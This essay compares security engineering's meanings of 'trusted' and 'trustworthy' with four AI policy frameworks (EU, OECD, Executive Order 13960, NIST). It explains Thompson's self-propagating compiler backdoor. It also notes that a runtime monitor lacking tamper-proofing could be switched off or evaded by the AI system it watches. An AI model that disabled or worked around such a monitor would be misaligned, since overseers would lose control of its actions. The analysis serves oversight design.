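# "Trustworthy AI" in policy and the meaning of trust in security engineering

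## What security engineers mean by trusted and by trustworthy

Governments and international bodies use the phrase "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence they consider fit to build, buy and rely on. Four influential policy texts use it: the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission; the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); US Executive Order 13960, which covers AI in federal agencies; and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each lists desirable properties or principles, such as transparency and accountability. Security engineers, who build computer systems to withstand attack and error, gave "trusted" and "trustworthy" their own meanings decades earlier. To them, a trusted component is one that can harm you. The difference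 matters when somebody certifies an AI system as trustworthy, because confirming that the system has every property on a list may not show what its safety depends on.

### Security policy, trusted, trustworthy

"Trusted" and "trustworthy" mean little to an engineer until somebody has written a security policy, which states what must never happen in a system or what must always hold. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the first chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook (2020), gives the example of a bank where credits and debits must balance in every transaction and two managers must authorise any transaction above $1,000,000.

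A policy is separate from the mechanism that enforces it, and can itself fail. Anderson points out that on 11 September 2001, airport screeners did their job of keeping out guns and explosives. The rules allowed knives with blades of up to three inches, so the hijackers got theirs through. A component can enforce a policy perfectly and still not prevent a harm that the policy doesn't cover.

*‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) attributes to the US Department of Defense the definition of a trusted system or component as "one which can break the security policy". Its military example is a mail guard, a filter that lets mail flow up from a Secret network to a Top Secret one but never down. If the guard fails, mail can flow down, so the guard is trusted. The same definition applies to a policy that your medical records stay confidential. An engineer would say that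 you trust your doctor, because he has access to the records and could leak them to the press through carelessness or malice. You do not trust a stranger who has no copy, because he cannot affect the policy, whether he likes you or not. You may think warmly of your doctor, or he may be the only doctor on the island where you live, but at the level of the system, trusting him means only that he is in a position to harm you.

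That definition of trusted doesn't imply that the component works. In his textbook, Anderson calls a component trustworthy if it won't fail. Gollmann (2006) writes in *Why Trust is Bad for Security* that engineers in the 1980s called a component trustworthy when it came with evidence that it could not fail in a way that violated security. The definition based on evidence is more useful because nobody can see by looking at a component that it will never fail, but people can have tests, proofs, a design simple enough to follow, and a record of use. Neumann (2007), in *Reflections on System Trustworthiness*, likewise ties any estimate of trustworthiness to "some sort of logical basis for confidence" that a system will meet its critical requirements. Here, trustworthy in the security sense means that there is good evidence that a component will not fail in the way that matters. Engineers call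 this evidence, together with the reasoning from it, assurance.

A component can have either property without the other, and all four combinations occur.

| | Trustworthy (good evidence that it will not fail) | Not trustworthy (no such evidence, or evidence against) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** (its failure can break the policy) | A mail guard small enough for its evaluators to have analysed and tested all of it | An intelligence employee with access to secret keys who sells them to a foreign diplomat |
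| **Not trusted** (its failure cannot break the policy) | A scrupulous doctor in another town who has never held your records | A large operating system sealed inside a compartment, with a small kernel guarding the walls |

The employee comes from Ross Anderson's textbook, where somebody sees him in an airport toilet stall, selling key material from the National Security Agency. The sealed operating system comes from *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* by OK Labs (2008), a company that was selling a microkernel, which is an operating system's core cut down to the least that can keep programs apart. The company wrote that customers could put all of Linux in a virtual machine on top of the microkernel and run it "without having to trust it". OK Labs was describing its own product, and the claim is true only for some policies. Linux is not trusted if the policy is that a fault in it must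 not reach the rest of the device, provided the microkernel does keep the two apart. But if the files inside Linux must not leak, Linux is trusted.

The problem cases are in the top right cell, where components are trusted but not trustworthy. Neumann thought there were many of these, because users often trust systems that do not deserve it. Engineers can respond in two ways. They can gather evidence on whether the component is sound and repair it if it is not. People outside the field tend to think only of this approach. Engineers can also redesign the system so that the component's failure no longer matters, which moves the component out of the top row.

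### Trusted for which policy

Whether a component counts as trusted depends heavily on the policy, as a case from British hospitals illustrates. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware infected machines in several hospitals, which shut down their networks to limit the spread. Ross Anderson reports that they then had to close their accident and emergency departments too, because X-rays now reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town instead of in an envelope.

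Whether that server is trusted depends on the policy. One policy might be that a surgeon must always be able to see the patient's X-ray during an operation. The server is trusted for this policy, because an outage would violate the policy. Another might be that nobody outside the clinical team may see the X-ray. If the hospital encrypts each image before sending it and the server never holds the key, the server is not trusted for this second policy, because it could lose, delay or leak the encrypted images without letting an outsider see the X-ray.

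So the question "is this component trusted?" has no answer until someone names a policy. Evidence about one policy also doesn't carry over to another. A proof that the encryption is sound would establish a good deal about confidentiality, but it wouldn't show whether the surgeon sees the picture. Safety engineers use the term "critical" in a similar way. In Anderson's account, a critical component is one whose failure could lead to an accident, given some hazard, so someone has to name the accident before calling a component critical.

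### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

Engineers have to work out which of a system's components are trusted, and the standard name for that set is the trusted computing base. The US Department of Defense (1985) set out the term in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, which it wrote to grade computers for handling classified information. The Orange Book defines the base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce a security policy, including hardware, software and firmware (the low-level software built into devices). Designers must build the base so that nothing outside it need be trusted to maintain protection. If a component outside the base can break the policy, the boundary is wrong.

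What the base includes depends on the machine and the policy. In a general-purpose computer, it includes key parts of the operating system and may include all of it. In an embedded system, such as the controller inside a larger machine, the policy may concern things that only the application handles, in which case the base includes the application too. The Department noted that the base can enforce a policy correctly only if administrators enter the right settings, such as each user's clearance. An administrator who enters Top Secret for someone cleared only to Secret breaks the policy even if every mechanism works.

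This makes the word "system" a source of error. Ross Anderson counts six meanings. The narrowest is a single product or component, and the widest includes the operating system, the applications, the IT staff, the internal users and managers, and the customers. He writes that vendors and evaluators mostly use the narrowest meaning, while businesses mostly use the widest. Someone who defines a trusted computing base for a product has therefore said little about the business that runs on it.

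The idea behind the base is older than its name. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly protected a machine by putting a barrier around it and its users, all of whom were cleared for everything. Sharing created a new threat, a legitimate user who writes programs to seize control of the machine. James P. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that a panel of specialists had proposed a reference monitor to address this threat.

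The monitor stands between subjects and objects. A subject is a user, or a program acting for one. An object is anything a subject might want to use, such as a file, another program or a printer. One can picture a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the permissions that this subject has for that object: read, write, execute. Whenever a program reaches for an object, the monitor looks up the cell and lets the attempt through only if the permission is there. The panel made three demands on the hardware and software that do this checking:

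1. It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter it, its checks are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If the designers let some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
3. It must be small enough to verify, which the panel spelled out as analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

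The panel then compared a computer of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, with these demands. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of sorts. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement off, so the check was not always invoked. If the whole of GCOS III was counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Penetration exercises against the system had also succeeded, which showed that it was open to tampering. The panel thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system then on sale.

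Testing alone could not show that such a system was secure. The military already used "tiger teams" to break into its own computers, and by 1972 no known team had failed. James P. Anderson argued that even if a team found nothing, the system's security would remain unknown, because the outcome would depend on how good the team was. The third demand exists because only something small can be checked completely.

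The panel also acknowledged that the monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that nobody has tapped the lines, and that the hardware works. Each of these is a dependency, meaning a component, person or assumption whose failure can lead to a violation of the policy even when the monitor works as designed.

### Why engineers shrink the trusted part

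Much of the work in security engineering since then has gone into keeping the trusted part of a system small. The Department of Defense wanted this trusted base to be as simple as its functions allow, and warned that confidence in it gets harder to justify as its code grows. A system whose base included nearly the whole system could earn only a low grade, because testers can't try every case in something so complex.

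Some arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose that each component in the base is sound with probability 0.99, that failures are independent, and that any single failure breaks the policy. The probability that all *n* components are sound is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all sound) = 0.99ⁿ

If each component has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 5 percent with 5 components, about 18 percent with 20, and about 50 percent with 69. To get the chance down to 5 percent while keeping all 20 components, the engineers would have to cut each component's chance of failure to about a quarter of 1 percent.

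The figure of 0.99 is invented for the example, and in practice it would not stay fixed. Smaller components are easier to check, so a small base benefits from having better parts as well as fewer of them. Merging 20 components into 5 large ones gains nothing, since all the old code can still fail. The gain comes from moving work out of the base so that its failure no longer threatens security. OK Labs said the security-critical code on its microkernel could be as small as 20,000 lines, and argued that such a base would have fewer faults than one of hundreds of thousands of lines, however expensive the process used to develop the larger one. This is also a sales claim, but the Department and the 1972 panel reasoned the same way.

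The weakest assumption in the calculation is independence. Components share suppliers, libraries, tools and the habits of the engineers who wrote them, so their failures tend to come together, and the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If the components all fail together or not at all, the probability that all are sound is 0.99 whether there are 20 of them or 5. If half of each component's 1 percent chance of failure comes from one shared cause and the rest from separate causes, the probability is about 0.90 for 20 components and 0.97 for 5. Both figures are higher than under independence, but shrinking the base now helps less, because removing components does not remove the shared cause, which makes all of them fail at once.

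Correlation does the most harm where a design relies on a second line of defence. The bank that requires two managers to approve a large transfer is an example. If each would approve a fraudulent transfer with probability 0.01, and they decide independently, both approve it one time in 10,000. If half of each manager's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a superior who pressures them both, the figure rises to about one in 200, which is fifty times higher. Ross Anderson similarly remarks that cloud services can be more reliable on average while their failures become bigger, more complex and correlated. The British hospitals had standby generators but no standby network.

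### Thompson's compiler

Nearly all software depends on compilers, and this shared dependence is easy to overlook. People write programs as source code, which other people can read. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into the instructions that a machine runs. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could be made to compromise everyone who used it without leaving a trace in any source code.

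The trick has three steps. First, an attacker alters the compiler so that it inserts a secret password, which opens any account, whenever it translates the login program. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will find the alteration. Second, the attacker adds another alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a new version of itself. Third, the attacker builds this compiler once, installs it, and deletes both alterations from its source code. The source code of both programs is now clean, but each new compiler built with the old one still contains both alterations, and each login program it produces accepts the secret password.

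An inspector who reads every line of source code will pass the system, because the flaw is not in the source code. Although she has carefully examined the right programs, the policy that only authorised people may log in still depends on something she never looked at.

Security engineers had already considered this danger by 1972, when James P. Anderson reported that the makers of security software must either have their compilers certified free of "trap-doors", meaning hidden ways around the controls, or have some independent means of checking what the compilers produce. The second option is more promising because it examines the instructions that actually run. But engineers must then rely on the checking tool, which was itself compiled. The checking has to stop at a tool or a person that everyone accepts without further proof, and engineers can choose that point and document it.

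The example also fits poorly with the Orange Book's definition of a trusted computing base. A compiler that ran last year in another building is hardly a mechanism "within" the computer that runs today. But the compiler's failure can break the policy, so it belongs in the base by the Department's own test for what the base includes. The test is the better guide, and it means the base has to include everything that enforcing the policy depends on, wherever and whenever it was used.

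### How "trusted" came to sound like a recommendation

In 2006, Gollmann traced how the use of the word had changed. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of military secrecy in which, roughly, a program may not write information to a place with a lower classification than its own. The model's "trusted subjects" were the programs exempt from that rule. By Gollmann's account, "trusted" and "trustworthy" had clearly distinct meanings in the 1980s: trusted components could hurt you, and trustworthy components came with reasons to believe that they would not.

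Gollmann finds this blurring of the two terms in "trusted computing", an industry programme to make personal computers safer on the internet. Its sponsors founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999 and later reorganised it as the Trusted Computing Group. Their design rests on "roots of trust", which the group's glossary defined as components that must always behave as expected, because nobody can detect their misbehaviour. This is the old meaning of "trusted". But in the same entry, the group added that the roots together make it possible to describe the characteristics that affect the platform's trustworthiness. Gollmann objected to this leap. The entry starts with components that one has no choice but to rely on and ends with a platform that one has reasons to rely on, so a reader concludes that a trusted system is one that will work.

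The group did offer some reason for trust through attestation, a mechanism that lets a person check remotely that a computer has the configuration its owner advertises. Attestation provides real evidence of which software is present, but a computer can pass the check even if the advertised program has flaws.

Programmers also introduced this ambiguity when they began calling code with many privileges "trusted" and code with few "untrusted" in systems such as Java, where the program itself carries access rights. Gollmann accepts that this usage fits the original definition, because an attacker who finds a flaw in privileged code can take over the machine. But "trusted" also suggests that somebody has vetted the code, and "untrusted" makes a restriction sound like an insult, when programs and people are usually restricted because they don't need the access.

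His chronology perhaps dates the confusion a little too late, since it had begun before any company had a product to sell. The Department of Defense's 1985 glossary defines a "trusted computer system" as one with sufficient safeguards to process information of several classifications at the same time. Calling the safeguards sufficient is a favourable judgement, so "trusted" here means that the system has already been found to deserve confidence. The same document also gave engineers the term "trusted computing base", in which "trusted" does not imply that anyone has yet found a reason for confidence.

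Ross Anderson campaigned against trusted computing and enjoyed the double meaning of its name, which he called "almost an in-joke". He thought the technology would protect software vendors and the music and film industries from the computer's owner, so he considered the name accurate, because a trusted computer is one that can break your security. He said the same of the "Trusted Third Party" that Al Gore proposed in the late 1990s, a service that would keep copies of people's decryption keys in case they or the FBI needed them. That name was accurate in the Defense Department's sense, since whoever holds the spare key can read the messages, though critics mocked it as marketing.

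Gollmann concluded that most of these fields should state their aims without the word "trust". Trusted computing bases, he wrote, "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". He saw no harm in specialists using "trust" for a concept of their own, provided they all know what they mean. The harm comes when they talk to other fields, and especially to the public. A general audience, such as the readers of a policy on trustworthy AI, takes "trusted" in its ordinary sense, and supplying the technical definition may mislead them further.

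## How four policy texts define trustworthy AI

The four policy texts address a general audience that includes companies, ministries, federal agencies and the public. Each text describes trustworthy AI with a list, rather than starting from a security policy, which is an engineer's statement of what must never happen in a system. Some items on the lists describe an AI system, and others describe how its makers behave or how a government agency uses it. Here, "listed property" means any of these items.

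### The EU expert group's guidelines, April 2019

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, describes how it wrote its ethics guidelines. Its 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. They published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and released the final, voluntary guidelines on 8 April 2019. Smuha writes that the group wanted to go beyond another list of principles, because a company could endorse a voluntary text as an "empty PR-exercise" and change nothing.

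The guidelines start with abstract ideas and become more concrete. Trustworthy AI has three components, being lawful, ethical and robust, and the experts considered each of them necessary but not sufficient. They then set out four ethical principles drawn from human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions and contest them. From these they derived seven requirements:

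1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody oversees the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, has a fallback plan, and is accurate, reliable and reproducible.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers respect privacy, look after the quality of their data and control access to it.
4. Transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with an AI system.
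5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible and involve the people it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system is sustainable, and its makers consider its effects on society and democracy.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, its makers report harm, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

The experts called these requirements "of equal importance" and left developers to settle conflicts between them in each context. A fallback plan for a failing system therefore ranks equally with environmental sustainability until developers consider a particular use. The list was also a compromise. Smuha reports that the group's members, like the public commenters, disagreed sharply about whether the guidelines should discuss artificial general intelligence.

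The sources differ on whether the list describes AI systems or the people and processes behind them. In Smuha's summary, the actors and processes involved in AI systems should be lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that presents the guidelines, applies the same three words to the AI itself, and lists the seven requirements as ones that AI systems should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy". The difference matters because an inspector would look at a company's records and contracts to find out whether it obeys the law, but would have to test its software to find out whether the software resists attack. AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research task force had already asked whether the AI or the people behind it should be trustworthy in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, their comment on the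 December 2018 draft.

The final guidelines answer that both should be. Their glossary acknowledges that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines, but the experts wanted readers to be able to trust the systems as well as the people and processes around them. The glossary defines trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, as one party's willingness "to depend on another in a risky situation", or as both together. The security engineer's definition also involves risk and dependence, but it doesn't require willingness, so the patient with only one doctor on his island trusts her by that definition even if he doesn't by the glossary's.

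One passage of the guidelines, in a section on technical methods, comes close to security engineering. The experts recommended turning the requirements into procedures, or constraints on procedures, and building these into the system's architecture. They suggested a "white list" of behaviours or states that the system should always follow and a "black list" of those it should never enter. A separate process could then monitor whether the system complies while it runs. Together, the two lists would amount to a security policy, and the monitoring process looks like the reference monitor that James P. Anderson's panel proposed in 1972.

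But the panel also required a monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to verify. The experts set no such conditions, so a developer could follow their advice with a monitor that the AI system can switch off, or one that sees only some of its actions. In this passage, the experts call for constraints and offer monitoring as a way to check them, but they don't require anything that would make the constraints hold against a system that tries to work around them.

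The guidelines remain voluntary, although the European Union passed the AI Act in 2024. Under Article 1, the Act's purposes include promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's list of definitions does not include trustworthy AI, and its preamble refers to the expert group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. A company's legal duties come from the Act's own rules, including those on assessing whether a system meets the Act's requirements.

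### The OECD principles, May 2019

Six weeks after the EU group published, ministers from OECD member countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts had done the preparatory work in four meetings. The Recommendation is not legally binding, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* points out, but it has wide support. By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to it, including eight non-members, Brazil and Singapore among them (OECD, 2024). *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the 2024 revision, puts the total at 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union.

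The Recommendation contains five "values-based" principles and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and job training. Most of the principles set out what people should do. Stakeholders, meaning everyone involved in or affected by AI systems, should pursue inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI actors, the people and organisations with an active role in a system's life, should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. They should also commit to transparency and explainability, which includes giving people enough information to challenge a decision that harms them. The principle on robustness, security and safety instead describes the AI systems themselves. The remaining principle is accountability, under which the OECD now also places its provisions on traceability and risk management.

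The OECD does not rank the principles. It calls them complementary and wants readers to consider them as a whole.

The OECD Recommendation on AI does not define trustworthy AI. It opens with definitions of five terms (AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders), but does not define "trust" or "trustworthy". The heading "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" could mean that AI becomes trustworthy when people follow the principles, or that the AI is already trustworthy and the principles explain how to look after it. The first reading makes more sense because governments adopted the text to shape AI still in development. On that reading, trustworthiness depends mostly on what people have done, so an inspector can't establish it by examining the system alone.

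The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to clarify that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In May 2024 it made broader changes to address misinformation and the misuse of AI systems. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. An unchanged system that nobody could safely shut down might therefore have satisfied the wording of the safety principle in April 2024 but not in June.

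Governments have used the Recommendation widely. The OECD reported in 2024 that 41 of the adhering countries had a national AI strategy, and that the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention had both adopted the Recommendation's definition of an AI system. It found that most of the strategies focus on inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, research investment, and building skills. It did not mention robustness, security and safety among these common themes, though this is weak evidence of neglect because the OECD was giving examples. Still, the findings show that a government can draw on the principles and give most of its attention to things other than safety.

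### Executive Order 13960, December 2020

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020, near the end of his first term. It appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). Of the four texts, only this one binds the organisations it addresses. When federal agencies design, develop, acquire or use AI, they "shall adhere" to nine principles:

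1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values.
2. Purposeful and performance-driven: the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and the agency can assess and manage those risks.
3. Accurate, reliable and effective: the agency uses the AI for the purposes for which its makers trained it.
4. Safe, secure and resilient.
5. Understandable to experts, users and others, as appropriate.
6. Responsible and traceable: people have clear roles, and the agency documents what it does.
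7. Regularly monitored: the agency tests its AI against these principles and can switch it off.
8. Transparent to Congress, the public and others.
9. Accountable: the agency enforces safeguards, audits its compliance with them and trains its staff.

The order does not cover the Defense Department, agencies that belong wholly to the intelligence community, or AI in defence or national security systems, although agencies must follow other guidelines there. It also excludes research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors and map applications. The order gives people outside the government no right to enforce it in court.

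Most of the principles concern what an agency does with AI. A vendor can supply accurate software, but it can't ensure that the agency will use the software for the right purpose, train its staff or tell Congress, so a certificate for the product would cover only part of what the order requires. The third principle also fits some products better than others. An agency can say what a program for detecting tax fraud was meant to do, but a general chatbot wasn't trained for any particular government task.

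The order does not rank the nine principles or define trust. The word "trustworthy" appears only in its title. The body calls on agencies to use AI in ways that foster "public trust and confidence", which is a goal about how people regard the government.

The order requires each agency to make a yearly inventory of its AI uses, except classified and sensitive ones, and to look for any that conflict with the order. Within 120 days of finishing the inventory, the agency must have a plan to correct or retire each conflicting use. It should then try to carry out the plan within 180 days of approving it, if its resources allow. None of the other three texts sets a deadline for correcting or retiring an AI system.

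The order left the detailed guidance to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Congress referred to the order in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires the budget office to consider the nine principles when it writes guidance on AI and requires agencies to keep inventories. In April 2025 the office replaced its 2024 guidance memorandum with a new one, M-25-21.

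### The NIST framework, January 2023

NIST wrote its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: they are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, which includes keeping harmful bias under control.

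These are characteristics of systems, but NIST also ties them to the behaviour of organisations, the choice of data and models, and the people who oversee the system. It expects a designer and a deployer to see the same characteristic differently.

Only NIST gives its list a structure. "Valid and reliable" is the base because it is a necessary condition for trustworthiness. NIST takes its definitions of both terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Validating a system means confirming with objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The requirement for evidence resembles what engineers call assurance. Both definitions depend on someone first specifying the use or the conditions.

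NIST also gives "accountable and transparent" a special place by relating it to all the other characteristics. NIST says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but that people have difficulty telling whether an opaque system is any of these. Transparency therefore helps people gather evidence about the other characteristics. NIST distinguishes transparency, which helps explain what happened in a system, from explainability, which covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which covers why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

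The chapter does not define trust. NIST calls trustworthiness a social concept and a matter of degree, and adds that it is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Read literally, the last part of this describes a minimum. If an organisation could score each characteristic from 0 to 1, the trustworthiness of its system would be

T = min(c₁, c₂, …, c₇)

Suppose a system scores 0.5 on privacy and 0.9 on each of the other six characteristics. Its trustworthiness is the minimum score, 0.5, and making the system more accurate would not raise it. If engineers then raise privacy to 0.7 with a technique that makes decisions harder to interpret, "explainable and interpretable" might fall to 0.7. The minimum would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, so anyone who judges by it should accept the change. Anyone who judges by the average should be indifferent, because it would stay at about 0.84.

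NIST provides no such scores. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting and that their relative importance varies. The sentence about the weakest characteristics is therefore better read as a warning that excellent transparency can't make up for poor security. Finding the weakest characteristic also differs from finding the weakest component. Engineers who know that a particular server can break the policy know what to repair or replace, but a low security score doesn't show them where the problem is.

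The list may soon change. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note on critical infrastructure, and by July 2026 it had posted a notice above the online chapter that it was revising the framework.

### How the lists differ

| | EU guidelines (2019) | OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Executive Order 13960 (2020) | NIST framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Author** | 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed | Ministers of OECD countries, with preparation by an expert group | President Trump | A US standards agency |
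| **Legal force** | Voluntary | Not legally binding | Binding on most civilian federal agencies; gives outsiders no right to enforce it | Voluntary |
| **What the items describe** | AI systems, and the people and processes around them | Mostly the conduct of people and organisations | Mostly an agency's use of AI | AI systems in their social setting |
| **Items** | 7 requirements, under 3 components and 4 principles | 5 principles | 9 principles | 7 characteristics |
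| **Ranking** | Equal importance | None; readers should consider them as a whole | None | "Valid and reliable" is the base |
| **Definition of trust** | In the glossary | None | None | None in the chapter on trustworthiness |

All four lists include safety, security, transparency and accountability. They also cover privacy to some extent, although the order mentions it mainly as something the law already protects. The EU group and the OECD list environmental sustainability, which neither American text has as a separate item. NIST treats whether a system does its job as the base for everything else, while the EU group gives accuracy and reliability less weight, including them in one of its seven requirements.

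These differences affect what a certificate could mean. Suppose a company's medical software is accurate and secure but uses a lot of energy. An assessor using NIST's list might have no complaint, one using the EU list would have to ask about the energy, and one using the order's list would need to visit the agency that bought the software. All three might write "trustworthy AI" in their reports, so a reader would need to know which list each had used.

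### Safety in the four texts

Even the items that all four lists share, such as safety, differ between the texts. The EU group pairs safety with technical robustness. According to the Commission's summary, a system needs a fallback plan in case something goes wrong and must be accurate, reliable and reproducible, so that people can minimise and prevent unintentional harm. The summary does not specify how much harm is acceptable.

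The OECD says systems should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks, whether in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse", or other adverse conditions. This threshold is vague, since an assessor would have to decide which risks are unreasonable. But a developer couldn't excuse an accident by saying that the user had ignored the instructions if that was foreseeable.

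Executive Order 13960 requires agencies to ensure the safety, security and resilience of their AI applications, including resilience against malicious attack. The order does not define safety, so each agency must largely define it for itself.

NIST has the most exact definition, which it again takes from an ISO standard. AI systems should "not under defined conditions" lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This identifies the harms and limits the requirement to defined conditions, but NIST does not specify who should define them.

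A hypothetical case shows how much the limit matters. A federal hospital buys software that suggests drug doses. The developer tested it on adults and limited its conditions of use to adult patients. A doctor enters a child's details, and the software suggests an adult dose.

Each of the four texts gives grounds for criticism, but of different faults and different people. The software may still count as safe under NIST's definition, because the danger arose outside the defined conditions. It would not necessarily count as trustworthy, because NIST's definition of robustness, which is part of "valid and reliable", covers unanticipated uses and says that a system in an unexpected setting should minimise potential harm to people. The safety failure is clearer under the OECD's wording, since misuse by a hurried doctor is foreseeable. An assessor using the EU guidelines would ask about the fallback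 plan, such as a pharmacist who checks every dose. Under the executive order, the hospital has broken the third principle, and perhaps the fourth, by using the software for a purpose outside its training.

The phrase "under defined conditions" could be a loophole, because a developer who narrows the conditions enough can make almost any system safe by definition, but it also makes the definition testable. An assessor can't check that a system will never endanger anyone under any circumstances, but can check a safety claim, meaning a statement that a specific harm will not occur under stated conditions. An example is "This software will not suggest a lethal dose for an adult patient, provided that the nurse has entered the right weight." Making such a claim resembles the engineer's practice of naming a policy before asking which components could break it. This claim depends, among other things,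 on the nurse's accuracy and the hospital's ability to keep children's records out of the software. NIST's definition leaves room for claims like this, but an organisation that reports only that its system is "safe" has not made one.

### Warnings against using the lists as checklists

Two of the texts state that completing a checklist does not make an AI system trustworthy. The EU experts wrote that ensuring trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes". They expected developers to keep identifying requirements, evaluating solutions and improving results throughout a system's life, and to involve the people affected. They also warned that their list of assessment questions would never be exhaustive. NIST wrote that addressing the characteristics individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness".

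NIST's reason is that the characteristics interact. A technique that protects privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and the loss of accuracy can affect fairness. If an organisation assigned a separate team to each of the seven characteristics, every team could report good results while making another team's problem worse. The OECD's instruction to consider its principles as a whole suggests the same concern, though it gives no examples.

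The executive order contains no comparable warning. It requires agencies to keep testing their AI, which guards against assuming that a system that passed once will pass again. But it also requires them to document compliance with their safeguards, and an understaffed agency may find it easier to write the documents than to implement the safeguards.

In July 2020, after companies and other organisations had tried out the assessment questions, the European expert group published a final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The European Commission describes it as a tool that turns the guidelines into a "(self-assessment) checklist". This is consistent with the experts' warning, because a checklist can remind people what to examine without settling whether the system is trustworthy. Smuha describes the group's task as working out what concrete steps a developer should take to ensure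 human autonomy, or a deployer to ensure transparency, and people who want such steps will probably welcome a checklist.

A form can't settle conflicts between its items, however. NIST acknowledges that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size without revealing which side to favour. That choice depends on the values at stake in the particular setting, and NIST asks organisations to make it openly and be able to justify it.

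## Trust as a goal of policy and as a risk in security

The bodies that wrote the lists hoped to guide developers. They also expected people to trust AI that has the listed properties, use it more as a result, and benefit from using it. Security engineers, by contrast, try to trust as little as possible, because anything they have to trust can break their security policy.

### Trust as a route to adoption

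The European Commission explained this reasoning most openly in a 2020 White Paper. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) examines it together with the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake". It wanted rules that would create an "ecosystem of trust" and give citizens the confidence to use AI. Its proposal for the Act then aimed both to promote uptake and to deal with the risks.

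The OECD, the White House and NIST reasoned similarly. In the preamble to its Recommendation, the OECD calls the trustworthiness of AI systems a key factor in their spread. Executive Order 13960 bases its requirements for agencies on the view that AI adoption will depend heavily on public trust. NIST expected that organisations that manage AI risks would make their systems more trustworthy and so build public trust.

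The EU expert group's December 2018 draft called trust a prerequisite for developing, deploying and using AI. AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss co-authors thought this empirical claim was wrong, because people typically use AI services without knowing that AI is involved, or because they have no alternative. Laux and colleagues make a similar point about public services, which citizens often have to use and pay for whether or not they want AI involved.

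If the critics are right, adoption can rise while trust stays low, so wide use is weak evidence of what people think of a system. A security engineer would still say that these users trust the system, because its failure can harm them.

### Reinhardt's review of about 100 guidelines

In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (2022), the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt examined how AI guidelines use the idea of trust. She pooled the documents that five earlier overviews had covered and added some that these had missed or excluded. She started with more than 120 documents from governments, companies and research institutions, and had roughly 100 after removing duplicates. She looked at who was supposed to trust whom, what was supposed to make AI trustworthy, and what trust was supposed to achieve, without starting from a fixed definition of trustworthiness.

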